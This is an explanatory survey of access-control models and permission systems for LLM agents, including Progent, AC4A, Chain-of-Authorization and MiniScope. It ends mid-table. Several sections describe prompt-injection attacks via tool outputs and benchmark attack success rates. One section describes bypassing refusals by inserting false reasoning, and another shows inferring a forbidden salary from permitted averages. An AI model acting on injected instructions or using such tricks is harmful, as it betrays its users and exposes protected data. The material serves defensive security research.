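Designers often claim that their policy language is more expressive than another. Garrison and Lee (2015) explain in *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* that this should mean the first system could replace the second, representing all the same policies and changing them in equivalent ways. The usual proof is a simulation, which maps the second system's states and commands to those of the first. Researchers have defined simulation in very different ways, and some definitions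 are too weak to be useful.

Some of the earliest definitions required only that the two systems be able to grant the same permissions. Suppose the old system lets Planner have permission to draft payments or to approve them, but not both, and the new system has no such limit. The systems pass this test because each permission is available in both, but the new one lets Planner approve payments it drafted itself.

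Tripunitara and Li proposed a stricter test, the state-matching reduction. It pairs each question about the old system with one about the new system, and two states match if paired questions have the same answers in both. Every state that either system can reach must match a state that the other can reach. The payment example fails this test because Planner can end up with both permissions in the new system. When a reduction exists, anything that is always, sometimes or never true in the old system has the same status in the new one.

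Masoumzadeh and colleagues leave out policy changes and ask only which decisions a fixed set of rules can describe. Their basic unit is the condition minterm, an assignment of true or false to every condition. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ minterms, and exactly one matches any given request. The meaning of a policy is the set of minterms it permits.

Take three conditions for outgoing mail:

- c1: Alice has approved the message
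- c2: the recipient works at the company
- c3: the message contains salaries

A company wants to permit mail when c1 or c2 is true, but never when c3 is true. It can write this with negated conditions and permit rules only:

```
permit if  c1 and not c3
permit if  c2 and not c3
```

Or it can avoid negation and use a deny rule that overrides the others:

```
permit if  c1
permit if  c2
deny   if  c3
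```

Both policies permit the same three of the eight minterms: only c1 true, only c2 true, and only c1 and c2 true. The policies are therefore equivalent, although their rules differ.

Masoumzadeh's team studied six models. Rules in the "Negation" model can negate conditions but can only permit. The other five models have both permit and deny rules but can't negate conditions. Their abbreviations start with the default (DD for default deny, DP for default permit), followed by the conflict strategy.

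| Model | Default | Conflict strategy | Policies it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation** | deny | no conflicts arise | all |
| **DDFA** | deny | first applicable | all |
| **DDDO** | deny | deny overrides | those whose permitted set is convex |
| **DPPO** | permit | permit overrides | those whose denied set is convex |
| **DDPO** | deny | permit overrides | those where more true conditions never remove access |
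| **DPDO** | permit | deny overrides | those where more true conditions never add access |

A set of minterms is convex if, whenever it contains two minterms and every condition true in the first is also true in the second, it also contains every minterm between them. The mail policy's permitted set is convex, so DDDO can express the policy. DDPO can't, because making c3 true removes access. DPDO can't either, because making c1 true can add access. DPPO can't because the denied set isn't convex. The policy denies a message when no condition is true and when c1 and c3 are true, but permits it when only c1 is true.

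DDDO also cannot express some policies. Suppose mail to outsiders must carry a legal notice and internal mail must not. The policy permits a message when "the recipient is an outsider" and "the message has the notice" are both true or both false, but denies it when only one is true. That denied case leaves a gap in the permitted set, so no list of DDDO rules can express the policy.

These results put Negation and DDFA at the top of a hierarchy of models. Below them, DDDO and DPPO each express some policies that the other can't, and the policies they share are exactly those that DDPO or DPDO can express. DDPO and DPDO share only two policies, one that permits everything and one that denies everything.

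Cedar supports both negated conditions and deny rules. According to Masoumzadeh and colleagues, deny rules add no expressive power once conditions can be negated. Cedar's `forbid` is still useful because one rule can override permit rules that many people write separately. Without it, everyone who writes a permit rule for mail would have to remember to add "and not confidential".

A company that changes systems needs to know whether the new model can express its existing policy. Listing all the minterms quickly becomes impractical, since 30 conditions produce more than a billion. For the four less expressive models, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a policy can be converted from one to another. For a policy in Negation or DDFA, deciding whether any of those four can express it is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

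The proof for DDDO uses a short policy in which Ψ can be any logical formula over other conditions, written as a list of alternatives:

```
permit if  c1 and c2
permit if  not c1 and not c2
permit if  Ψ
```

If Ψ is always true, the policy permits everything, and DDDO can express that. If Ψ is false in some situation, the policy permits a request there when c1 and c2 are both true or both false, but denies it when only c1 is true. DDDO cannot express that pattern, for the same reason as in the legal notice example. A fast test for convertibility would therefore also be a fast test of whether Ψ is always true, and nobody has found a fast test that works for all such formulas.

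### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules of this kind to agents. Each rule names one tool and states which arguments to allow or forbid. Conditions can compare numbers, test the length of a list or match text against a pattern. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can also specify whether Progent, after blocking a call, stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message that explains the problem so the agent can try something else.

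A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates a risk, because the material that justifies a change may contain an injected instruction. Progent therefore uses a solver to compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

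```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes one permission while adding another. Suppose Planner may send mail to any address at Bo's company, and then finds Bo's address in a contact list. A rule that allows only that address is narrower, so Progent applies it at once. If a line in the Q3 report later leads the model to propose adding an outside address, the solver finds a call that only the new policy allows, and the change waits for approval.

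Shi's team calls the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. The guarantee doesn't limit how broad those permissions are at the start. If the first policy allows mail to anyone, an attacker can use the agent to email any address without expanding its permissions.

Organisations can add fixed rules that Progent checks before the task's own rules. Shi's team claims that the combination allows no more than the organisation's policy does, but their algorithm guarantees only that calls the organisation explicitly forbids stay forbidden. The task's rules decide any call that the organisation's rules don't mention, but they can't block a call that the organisation's rules allow. The combination is therefore looser than the intersection rule for grants.

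### Results on AgentDojo

Shi's team tested Progent on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in four settings: banking, Slack, travel booking, and a workspace with email, calendars and files. In the attacks, a tool returns text containing an instruction to do something else, such as an unauthorised task using the user's account. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. A defence needs good results on both, because refusing every tool call would stop the attacks but also prevent the agent from doing the user's tasks.

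With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, the attack success rates were:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **No defence** | 39.9% |
| **First policy only, no updates** | 2.5% |
| **Updates, with every expansion approved** | 1.0% |
| **Updates, with a person reviewing the policies** | 0% |

With the defence, utility stayed close to the undefended level. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. An older defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, lost more utility and stopped fewer attacks.

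The headline result of 1.0% comes from tests in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also meant the solver's check blocked nothing. The improvement came from rules written by a model, and most of it was already present with the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. The tests also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so they mainly measure whether Progent prevents harmful actions rather than unnecessary reading.

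How often attacks succeed on an unprotected agent depends heavily on the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 6.8%, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and the model that wrote the rules had allowed them. Rules written by hand stopped every attack on ASB.

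Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If Alice asks for a data set under $100, a seller can plant text that leads Planner to choose the seller's data set over a better one at the same price. Progent also doesn't check the agent's messages to its user.

### Relationship engines and policy engines

Companies that sell authorisation software disagree about which design suits agents. AuthZed's *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) responds to Amazon's December 2025 announcement that it had built Cedar into AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AuthZed sells services based on SpiceDB, a relationship engine that competes with Cedar.

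AuthZed's best argument is that a policy engine depends on the application for its data. The engine may answer in microseconds, but the application first has to collect the relevant groups, folders and owners and send them to it. If someone leaves a team in the meantime, the engine decides on old information. A relationship engine stores these facts itself and can give every application the same answer. AuthZed expects this difference to matter more with agents, because people will create them in seconds, add them to teams and change their access during a task. It accepts that a policy engine is a good choice when the request contains everything needed for the decision, as when a filter checks a network address.

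The timings in the Cedar paper exclude fetching data, so they aren't evidence against this argument. Cedar also has no equivalent of Zanzibar's zookies, so an application that uses Cedar has to handle the new enemy problem itself.

AuthZed's comparison of code is weaker. It compares a Cedar photo-sharing example, which has 57 lines of data and 131 lines of schema, with a SpiceDB schema of about 20 lines. The SpiceDB version omits the data, which a company would still have to store as relationships. As printed, it also allows only accounts and albums to be members of a photo, so it can't give an individual user permission to view one. AuthZed also objects that the Cedar example would need a new rule for each photo. That is true of the example, but a single Cedar rule can let the members of a group view every photo shared with them.

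The best case for policy engines comes from Cutler and colleagues, who rewrote two of OpenFGA's own sample applications in Cedar, including their nested groups and folders. The results passed Cedar's validator. Rules can also use prices, recipients and other arguments that don't fit into a graph, and a solver can compare two versions of a policy before anyone deploys the new one. The team found no comparable analysis for Zanzibar-style systems, though they thought it might be possible. Amazon has a commercial interest in Cedar because it sells cloud services that use it.

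A rule can limit an agent's actions without predicting them. For example, Alice's $100 limit applies to every data set that Planner might find. This weakens another of AuthZed's arguments, that nobody can write a fixed policy for an agent whose actions are unpredictable.

The two designs already overlap. OpenFGA can attach conditions to tuples, and Cedar has a hierarchy of entities. For Alice's task, an enforcement point could use a relationship engine to check whether she may currently read the report, and a policy engine to check the price or recipient in Planner's call. It would allow the call only if both checks passed. The company would then have to keep two policies consistent, and Cedar's solver could analyse only one of them.

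## Permissions on tools, objects and fields

Relationship checks and attribute rules determine whether a principal may act on a resource, but not how much that resource covers. Alice could give Planner permission for a whole tool, one object the tool can reach, one field of that object, or particular values Planner may write to a field.

For the summary, Planner needs the number of people in each department. Suppose the staff table has columns for name, department and salary, and Planner opens it with a tool called `read_table`. Planner isn't allowed to write to the staff table, so the last row below uses the draft summary, which has a status field.

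| Grain | Permission | What Planner can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | call `read_table` | every table that the tool's own credential can open, in any folder |
| **Object** | read the staff table | every name, department and salary |
| **Field** | read the department column | the headcount of each department, without names or salaries |
| **Value** | set the draft's status to "ready for review" | Planner can pass the draft to Reader but can't mark it "approved" |

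Rules that check a tool call's arguments can enforce the limit on the status field. To enforce the limits on objects and fields, the system must also work out which ones a call will access, and many services don't do this.

### Object-level and property-level failures

Ordinary web services had this problem long before agents. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common security flaws, has a list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service. Broken object level authorisation ranked first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions. It occurs when a service checks whether a user may call a function but doesn't check whether the user may access the particular object. Suppose Dan may use `read_table` to open his team's budget, which is file 82. He changes the number in the request to 83, and the service sends him the staff table. A separate entry, broken function level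 authorisation, covers services that let users call functions they should not be able to call, such as those for administrators.

The two failures are harder to separate in practice. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) classifies more than 100 flaws that outside researchers reported to companies for rewards. In over a third of them, the user was allowed to call the function, but the service didn't check whether the user was allowed to change that particular object with it.

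Comparing the logged-in user's identity with an ID in the request fixes only a small subset of cases, according to the OWASP text in Netrun Security's *owasp api*. It wouldn't help with file 83, because a file number doesn't identify a person. A rule that only owners may open a file would stop Dan, but it would also stop Reader from reviewing Alice's draft.

An agent can cause this failure by accident, such as by guessing a file number or copying one from an injected line in the Q3 report. The tool's description may not help the agent avoid the mistake. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing APIs, gives developers no defined way to express permissions on objects. A tool built from such a description comes with a list of operations and arguments, but not of the files Planner may use in them.

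OWASP's 2023 list of API security risks added broken object property level authorisation, which concerns fields. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* explains that this entry merges two older ones, excessive data exposure and mass assignment. According to OWASP's *Broken Object Property Level Authorization*, an API is vulnerable if it exposes sensitive properties that the user should not read, or lets the user change properties that they should not be able to change.

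Excessive data exposure occurs when `read_table` returns whole rows and relies on an app to display only the departments. A person using the app never sees the salaries, but an agent receives them in the raw response. Mass assignment occurs when Planner adds `status: approved` to a request that updates the draft's text, and the service saves every field it receives. SC Media reports that OWASP advises returning only the data a function requires and accepting changes only to the properties a client should update.

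### Resource trees in AC4A

Limiting a field in one tool does little if another tool returns the same field. Sharma and Grossman therefore attach permissions in AC4A to resources, so that one permission governs every API call and web page that reaches a resource. In Progent, by contrast, a limit on arguments applies to a single tool.

Each application describes its resources as a tree in which every node covers everything below it. A calendar's tree could run from years to months to days. A value specification is a path through the tree with a value at each node, or the wildcard `?` for all values:

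| Specification | Resources it covers |
|---|---|
| `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` | events on 15 October 2026 |
| `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` | events on the 15th of every month in 2026 |
| `CreditCard(?)::Transaction(?)::Recent(5)` | the last five transactions across all credit cards |

A permission pairs a specification with an action. Applications define their own actions, typically read, write and create. A separate "create" action lets an agent add a calendar event without being able to alter existing ones. An agent given "write" permission to move one event can later use it to delete another event scheduled for the same date.

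A permission on a node always covers the nodes below it. If the staff table were a node with its columns below it, Alice couldn't grant the table and withhold the salary column, so she would have to grant the other columns one by one. The permission also covers any nodes added below later. Sharma and Grossman present this as a convenience, since a calendar application can add working hours below each day without breaking anyone's access. But if someone added a "bonus" column to the staff table, every agent with permission for the whole table could read it immediately.

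The trees don't handle amounts well. Permission for a checkout of less than $200 would need its own node, separate from the one for checkouts in general. Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons.

### Checking a calendar request

When Planner makes an API call, AC4A intercepts it and passes the operation's name and arguments to a permission function, which the application's developer writes. The function returns the resources and actions that the call needs. For each action, AC4A then subtracts what Alice has granted:

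```
remaining = the resources the call needs
for each resource g granted for this action:
    remaining = everything that difference(n, g) returns, for each n in remaining
allow this action exactly when remaining is empty
```

The application also supplies `difference(n, g)`, which returns the part of n that g doesn't cover. If a call needs several actions, AC4A allows it only if every action passes.

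Suppose Planner requests Alice's events from 12 to 14 October 2026 to find a time when she can go through the draft. Alice has granted "read" on `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(12)` and on `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(13)`.

1. The permission function returns 12, 13 and 14 October with the action "read". All three days are in the remaining set.
2. The grant for 12 October removes that day.
3. The grant for the 13th of every month removes 13 October.
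4. AC4A has no more grants to subtract, and 14 October remains, so it refuses the call.

AC4A's dashboard shows Alice the remainder, which is the missing permission. If she grants it for 14 October and Planner repeats the call, nothing remains and the call goes through. Adding an event on 12 October would still fail, because AC4A counts only grants for the same action.

The algorithm is sound if it never allows a call that needs something outside the grants. This depends on `difference`, which should satisfy

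```
n \ g  ⊆  difference(n, g)  ⊆  n
```

where `n \ g` is the part of n outside g. The inclusion on the left makes the algorithm sound. If it holds at every step, the final remainder contains everything the call needs that no grant covers, so the remainder can be empty only when the grants together cover the whole need. The inclusion on the right keeps AC4A from demanding permissions the call doesn't use.

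Sharma and Grossman's condition for soundness is too weak because it requires only the right-hand inclusion. A function that always returned the empty set would satisfy it and allow every call. They also call the algorithm sound when the function overstates what a grant covers, for instance by rounding intervals up. But if rounding extends a grant from 9:50 to 10:00, Planner can read ten minutes that Alice never granted.

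Returning more tags than a call still needs is safe, but it can block legitimate work. If a call needs three tags and a grant covers one, the function may return all three instead of the remaining two. The call could then fail even if Alice had granted all three tags separately, because no single grant would shorten the list. In Sharma and Grossman's tic-tac-toe example, a request for all past games fails even if the user has granted access to the only game that exists, since the function doesn't track which games there are.

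### AC4A on web pages

AC4A can't verify that a permission function is correct. For a request covering 1 January to 15 February, the function may return those 46 days or round up to two whole months. Rounding up may cause an unnecessary refusal. If the function returns only January, AC4A checks only January, and the call also delivers the first 15 days of February unchecked.

A web page can contain thousands of elements, too many to write a function for each, so AC4A uses a configuration file that links selectors (patterns that pick out parts of a page) to resources and actions. For Outlook's calendar, AC4A uses this file to read the month and year from a button on the page and link the grid of events to that month. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides every element the agent lacks permission for, and it checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

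Elements that match no selector stay visible, which is practical for logos and menus but departs from fail-safe defaults. If Outlook changed its page so that the selectors stopped matching, the agent could see the whole calendar. For API calls, developers can choose a safer default by requiring broad permissions for any operation the function doesn't recognise. Sharma and Grossman wrote their Outlook file without Microsoft's involvement, and they consider the work of writing and maintaining such mappings AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

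The prototype hides elements by placing solid boxes over them. This suits an agent that works from a picture of the page, but an agent that could read the page's underlying code might still find the hidden text.

Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A in two case studies with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model. In the first, a tic-tac-toe game, the agent could play freely but needed permission to view or delete past games. In the second, it booked a flight using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent couldn't read the calendar for June 2026 until the user granted permission, and that permission didn't let it read July or add an event on 29 June. With read permission for flights, it could search but couldn't book flight DL 1847 until the user gave it "create" permission for that flight. The wallet's credit card required another permission. The permissions had the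 same effect whether the agent used API calls or the browser.

Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered the forbidden requests in these case studies, and they report no error rates, timings or comparisons with other systems. The case studies show that one set of permissions can govern both kinds of agent, but they don't measure how often a mapping would be wrong or how much useful work AC4A would block.

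### Row filters, column masks and wrong totals

Databases can restrict access to parts of a table by rewriting queries. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) traces the method to Stonebraker and Wong's work in 1974. The system changes each query so that it can return only data the user is allowed to see, then runs it without further checks. A row filter adds a condition, such as "the department is sales". A column mask replaces protected values with blanks or a fixed value.

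Suppose the database lets Alice read salaries only in her own department, sales, and the staff table contains:

| Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | sales | $60,000 |
| Jonas | sales | $70,000 |
| Kim | marketing | $90,000 |
| Leo | marketing | $80,000 |

Planner, working for Alice, asks for the company's total salary bill:

```
Planner sends:      SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff
The database runs:  SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE department = 'sales'
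```

The database returns $130,000, although the correct total is $300,000. Planner receives no error and no sign of the filter, so it may report $130,000 as the company's total. Masks can cause similar mistakes. If a mask blanks out the marketing salaries, the average is $65,000 instead of $75,000, because SQL, the standard query language, ignores blanks in averages. If the mask replaces those salaries with zeros, the average is $32,500.

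In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) propose rejecting such queries instead. An administrator defines authorisation views, which are queries whose results a user may see. Users still write their queries against the full tables, and a query is valid if the system can answer it using only the information in the views. Researchers call silent rewriting the Truman model, after a film about a man who doesn't know he lives on a television set, and call rejecting invalid queries the non-Truman model.

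If Alice has a view of the sales salaries, the database can answer a query for the sales total but will reject one for the company total. Planner can then request the sales total and label it correctly.

Some queries are valid only because of the views' current contents, which Rizvi and colleagues call conditional validity. In *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, Zhang and Mendelzon define this to mean that a query over the views gives the same answer as the original query in every database state that agrees with those contents.

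For example, suppose Alice's view of the sales rows includes each person's projects, and another view shows how many people from each department work on each project. She asks for the total salary of everyone on the Q3 project. The database can answer if the views show that all of them are in sales, but it has to reject the same query if someone from marketing joins the project. The decision depends only on the contents of the views, so a rejection doesn't reveal anything Alice couldn't already see.

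Rejecting a query is better when the answer must be complete, such as a total, a count or whether anyone earns over $85,000. For an ordinary search, silent filtering usually works better, because Alice doesn't need an error every time the search covers a file she can't open. A database could also return the filtered result with a note that it is partial, and Planner could repeat that note in the summary.

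### Filtering retrieved documents

Many agents answer questions using retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends filtering this material by the user's permissions before it reaches the model.

If protected passages never reach the model, it can't disclose them. Giving the model everything and filtering its answer is less reliable, because the filter has to recognise protected information in any form. If Dan asks whether Kim earns more than Leo, the answer "yes" reveals something about their salaries without containing a figure. The model might also use a salary in a tool call, such as one that sends an email, before it writes an answer for the filter to check.

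Filtering beforehand can leave too few passages. If the system selects the ten best passages and then removes those Dan may not read, he could be left with two, even though other passages he may read ranked just below the top ten. The system can avoid this by searching only documents on Dan's list, which takes a reverse query, or by continuing down the ranking until it has ten permitted passages. The search index must also link each passage to its document so that the system can check current permissions. Otherwise, Dan could keep receiving passages from a folder he has lost access to.

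A document filter works only at the object level, so anyone who may read the Q3 report can see a salary quoted in it. Missing passages can mislead an agent just as a silent row filter can. If Planner finds nothing about redundancies in the documents it may read, it can't conclude that the company has no such plans.

### Knowledge in a model's weights

A company might instead fine-tune a model on its documents, which means continuing the model's training with them. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and one document may slightly change a great many of them. No identifiable part of the weights then corresponds to the staff table, so a policy has no object to name. The model can also answer Dan's question about a salary without opening a file, so an enforcement point has no access to intercept. Removing Dan's permission for the table therefore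 doesn't change the answers he can get from the model.

If developers train a separate model for each kind of protected material, the system can again check permissions on an object, in this case the model. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Authorization* that this scales badly as permissions become more complex. With ten kinds of material, for example, users could have 1,023 different combinations of permissions.

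Li's team instead trains one model to check permissions before it answers. Ordinary software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt, a part of the input that the user doesn't write, and attaches labels to documents and tools. The model first writes out which labels the request requires, which labels the user has, and whether they match. It should then follow this rule:

```
required = labels of the question, the supplied documents and the tools
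answer if required ⊆ the user's labels, otherwise refuse
```

The training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public, who have none. The team tested three fairly small models on five data sets covering knowledge in the weights, supplied documents and tool calls. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests.

The researchers also tried to get round the refusals with eight kinds of adversarial prompt, using questions about biological, chemical and computer security risks. The highest success rates, including those for plain requests with no attack, were:

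| Model | User has the wrong labels | User has no labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 0.27% | 9.12% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.27% | 0% |

A rate of 0.27% is about two of the 732 test questions. The smallest model was much less reliable with members of the public, for whom the success rate was 6.54% even without an attack.

For authorised users, accuracy on tool calls stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. A separate classifier that identified the permission each question required lost 13 to 14 points on MMLU.

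Li and colleagues also inserted false statements into one model's written reasoning, for example that an authorised user lacked permission. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning. The result also suggests an attack on the method, since someone who inserted a false "match" might obtain a forbidden answer.

The training teaches a model to refuse but doesn't remove the knowledge from its weights. The labels in these tests also stood for whole subjects, document titles or types of tool, so the results are little evidence that the method can protect a single salary. As with any model that makes access decisions, low failure rates in tests don't guarantee protection against an attacker who searches for exceptions. For documents and tool calls, ordinary software can compare the same labels without relying on the model. Chain-of-Authorization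 is therefore most useful for knowledge from training, where software can't make that comparison. A company that needs a guarantee should leave the staff table out of the training data.

### What permitted data can reveal

An agent can sometimes work out a forbidden value from data it may read. Suppose Planner may see the average salary in each department but no individual salaries. In a department of one, the average is that person's salary. The database could refuse to give averages for groups of fewer than five, but Planner can get round this by comparing two averages. If five people in the support department earn $64,000 on average, and the average rises to $66,000 when Omar joins, his salary must be:

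```
6 × 66,000 − 5 × 64,000 = 76,000
```

Limits on combinations of fields have a similar weakness. Suppose instead that Planner may see individual salaries, but only without names or departments. If Planner may also request a list of names, and the database returns both lists in the same row order, Planner can match each salary to a person using two queries that each follow the rule.

Details in a permitted record can also reveal something about a forbidden one. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, an agent may read Alice's calendar for this week but not for next week. If one of this week's events is labeled "weekly", the agent can infer that Alice will be busy at the same time next week. Sharma and Grossman say it is debatable whether this is a flaw in the application's permission function, and they consider it outside the scope of access control enforcement.

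The calendar application could hide the label from the agent, but the agent then couldn't tell Alice that the event repeats. The salary example is harder to fix because each average is legitimate on its own. To refuse the second, the database would have to check whether Planner had already received the first, and it still couldn't account for figures Planner got elsewhere.

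## Which permissions a task needs

Alice's request doesn't contain a complete grant for an enforcement point to apply. She named a folder, a spending limit and a recipient, but not the columns of the staff table or the outside services that Planner may use. Least privilege doesn't fill these gaps by itself, because the permissions Planner needs depend on how it decides to do the work.

### Choosing a plan before trimming its permissions

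Zhou and Zhang therefore make the choice of plan part of the problem. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the set of plans whose results would meet a required quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

```
a plan π in Π_q(g)  such that  A(π) ⊆ G
```

If several plans qualify, the system should compare their access, disclosure, cost, and the effort each requires from the user. If no plan qualifies, the system can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more limited result, or ask Alice what she meant.

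Suppose Planner has two plans for a headcount chart in Alice's summary, and both would produce an accurate chart:

| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Read the Q3 report** | yes | yes |
| **Read the staff table** | department column | all columns |
| **Send data to an outside chart service** | no | yes |
| **Write to the draft** | yes | yes |

The chart service accepts only complete tables, so the hosted plan needs every permission in its column. A program that trims permissions to fit that plan can't remove any, and the plan still discloses every salary to another company. Planner can avoid this only by choosing the local plan. A test that sets the plan in advance measures only the trimming, so it can't detect whether Planner would choose the local plan.

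Some plans are harder to rank. Suppose instead that the local program has to open the whole staff table, while the chart service needs only the department totals. The first plan exposes salaries to Planner, and the second discloses headcounts to an outsider. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so there is no single "least" set. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting both plans with their trade-offs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the same problem in OAuth scope catalogues. A broad scope may imply a narrower one, but two scopes can't be ranked this way if each allows something the other doesn't.

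Planner may also have to look at some data before it can tell which plan will work. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising limited exploration first, such as reading the staff table's column headings. Planner would then look for a plan that fits the permissions it has been granted and ask separately for any others.

### Sources of a policy

A system can obtain the limits for a task in several ways, and each relies on something that can be wrong:

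| Source of the policy | What the system has to trust | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| **An administrator writes it in advance** | the administrator's forecast of users' tasks | nobody foresaw the task |
| **A model derives it from trusted context** | the model and the selected context | an attacker can edit something marked as trusted |
| **A model infers it from the prompt** | the model's reading of the prompt | the request is vague or includes pasted text |
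| **A solver computes it for a proposed plan** | tool descriptions and the person who approves the result | the plan asks for more than the task needs |
| **A model describes each call and fixed rules decide** | the model's descriptions | a wrong description satisfies the rules |
| **The user approves each permission** | the user's attention | the user approves without reading |

Policies written in advance are predictable, but the same function may need different limits for different purposes. Planner might reasonably write to any of Alice's contacts when she wants to arrange a meeting, but it should write only to Bo when she wants the summary delivered. CSAgent, the system in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), stores separate rules for each purpose that developers anticipate, plus a fallback for other requests. A strict fallback blocks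 unforeseen tasks, and a loose one permits too much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that no static scheme can be a complete solution, because there are too many possible actions and they depend too much on context.

### Policies from trusted context

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian present in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), uses a language model to write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and any material the developer has marked as trusted, but not the untrusted documents the agent will read. It outputs limits on tool calls, with a plain-language reason for each limit, and ordinary software enforces them. Developers can ask the user to approve the policy before the task starts.

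Trusting more material makes the policy more precise but easier to attack. If the model can read the company's address book, it can limit Planner's mail to Bo's exact address, where it might otherwise have to allow every address at Bo's company. But if outsiders can edit their own entries, an attacker can influence the policy. The reason stated for a limit may also not match the limit, and Conseca relies on experts or automated checks to notice.

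*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca undermines its guarantees by assuming the policy-writing model is safe. It also describes an attack through the planning model, which does read untrusted text. An attacker who controls that model could have it predict the policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm.

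Other designs restrict when and how each source can affect permissions. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available, and sub-agents can receive only some of those permissions. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) divides each permission into fields and assigns each field to one source, such as the user's request or the tool's description. If the recipient field is assigned to Alice's request, a line in the Q3 report can't fill it in.

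Follow-up requests are harder to handle because by then the agent's working memory contains untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the memory and predicting a new policy would be secure but would make the agent lose what it had learned.

### Policies from the prompt

MCP Dev Summit's *Allowed to is Not Enough* (2026), a set of conference slides, outlines intent-based access control. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's message and the system matches names to entries in a trusted directory. The system then stores the permissions as relation tuples in OpenFGA, much like the tuples for task-based grants. For Alice's request, these permissions might allow Planner to read the Q3 report and send mail to `bo@partner.example`. If the report gives a new address for Bo, the permissions stay the same, because the system set the address before Planner opened the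 report.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues apply a similar approach to web services in *PAuth*. Submitting a task implicitly authorises only the operations it needs. A request to pay Bob $100 authorises that payment, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope would authorise transfers in general.

Both approaches depend on what the prompt contains. "Summarise Q3" doesn't mention the staff table, so the model has to guess whether Alice meant to include it. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain excessive requests. Alice could also include an attacker's words without noticing, for example by pasting in a customer's message.

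### MiniScope's calculation

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate permissions from the agent's proposed plan. They treat each OAuth scope as a group of tool calls and rank a scope as more sensitive if it allows more tools. An integer program, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices, then selects the scopes. In outline, it solves:

```
minimise    the total cost of the chosen scopes
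subject to  every tool call in the plan is allowed by a chosen scope
```

Suppose Planner needs to search Alice's mail and send one message. The mail service offers a read scope with 4 tools, a send scope with 1, and a full-access scope with 12. If the program minimizes the total number of tools, it chooses the read and send scopes, which have 5 together, over full access. Two sets of scopes could tie for the lowest total, and *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique.

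MiniScope starts with no permissions and prompts the user for any that the plan requires. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the permissions granted. These protections hold even if an attacker controls the model and the data that services return, provided that the services' tools behave as specified. But MiniScope works out the required permissions from the untrusted agent's plan. If an injected instruction adds a deletion to the plan, MiniScope correctly computes the permission to delete, and only the user can stop the deletion, by refusing that permission. MiniScope also can't stop Planner from writing to someone other than Bo once Planner has the scope for sending mail.

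Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the permissions directly. Proprietary models chose the optimal permissions 70 to 83% of the time, and open models 20 to 34%. MiniScope's own ranking of scopes determines which permissions count as optimal, so these figures measure how often a model agrees with that ranking, not how often its choices would cause harm. MiniScope added 1 to 7% to running time, and its solver also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

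### MetaPermit's five questions

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the decision between a model and a fixed policy. For each tool call, a language model answers five questions by choosing from set values. Suppose an injected line leads Planner to propose emailing the staff table to an outside address. The answers should be:

| Question | Possible values | The injected email |
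|---|---|---|
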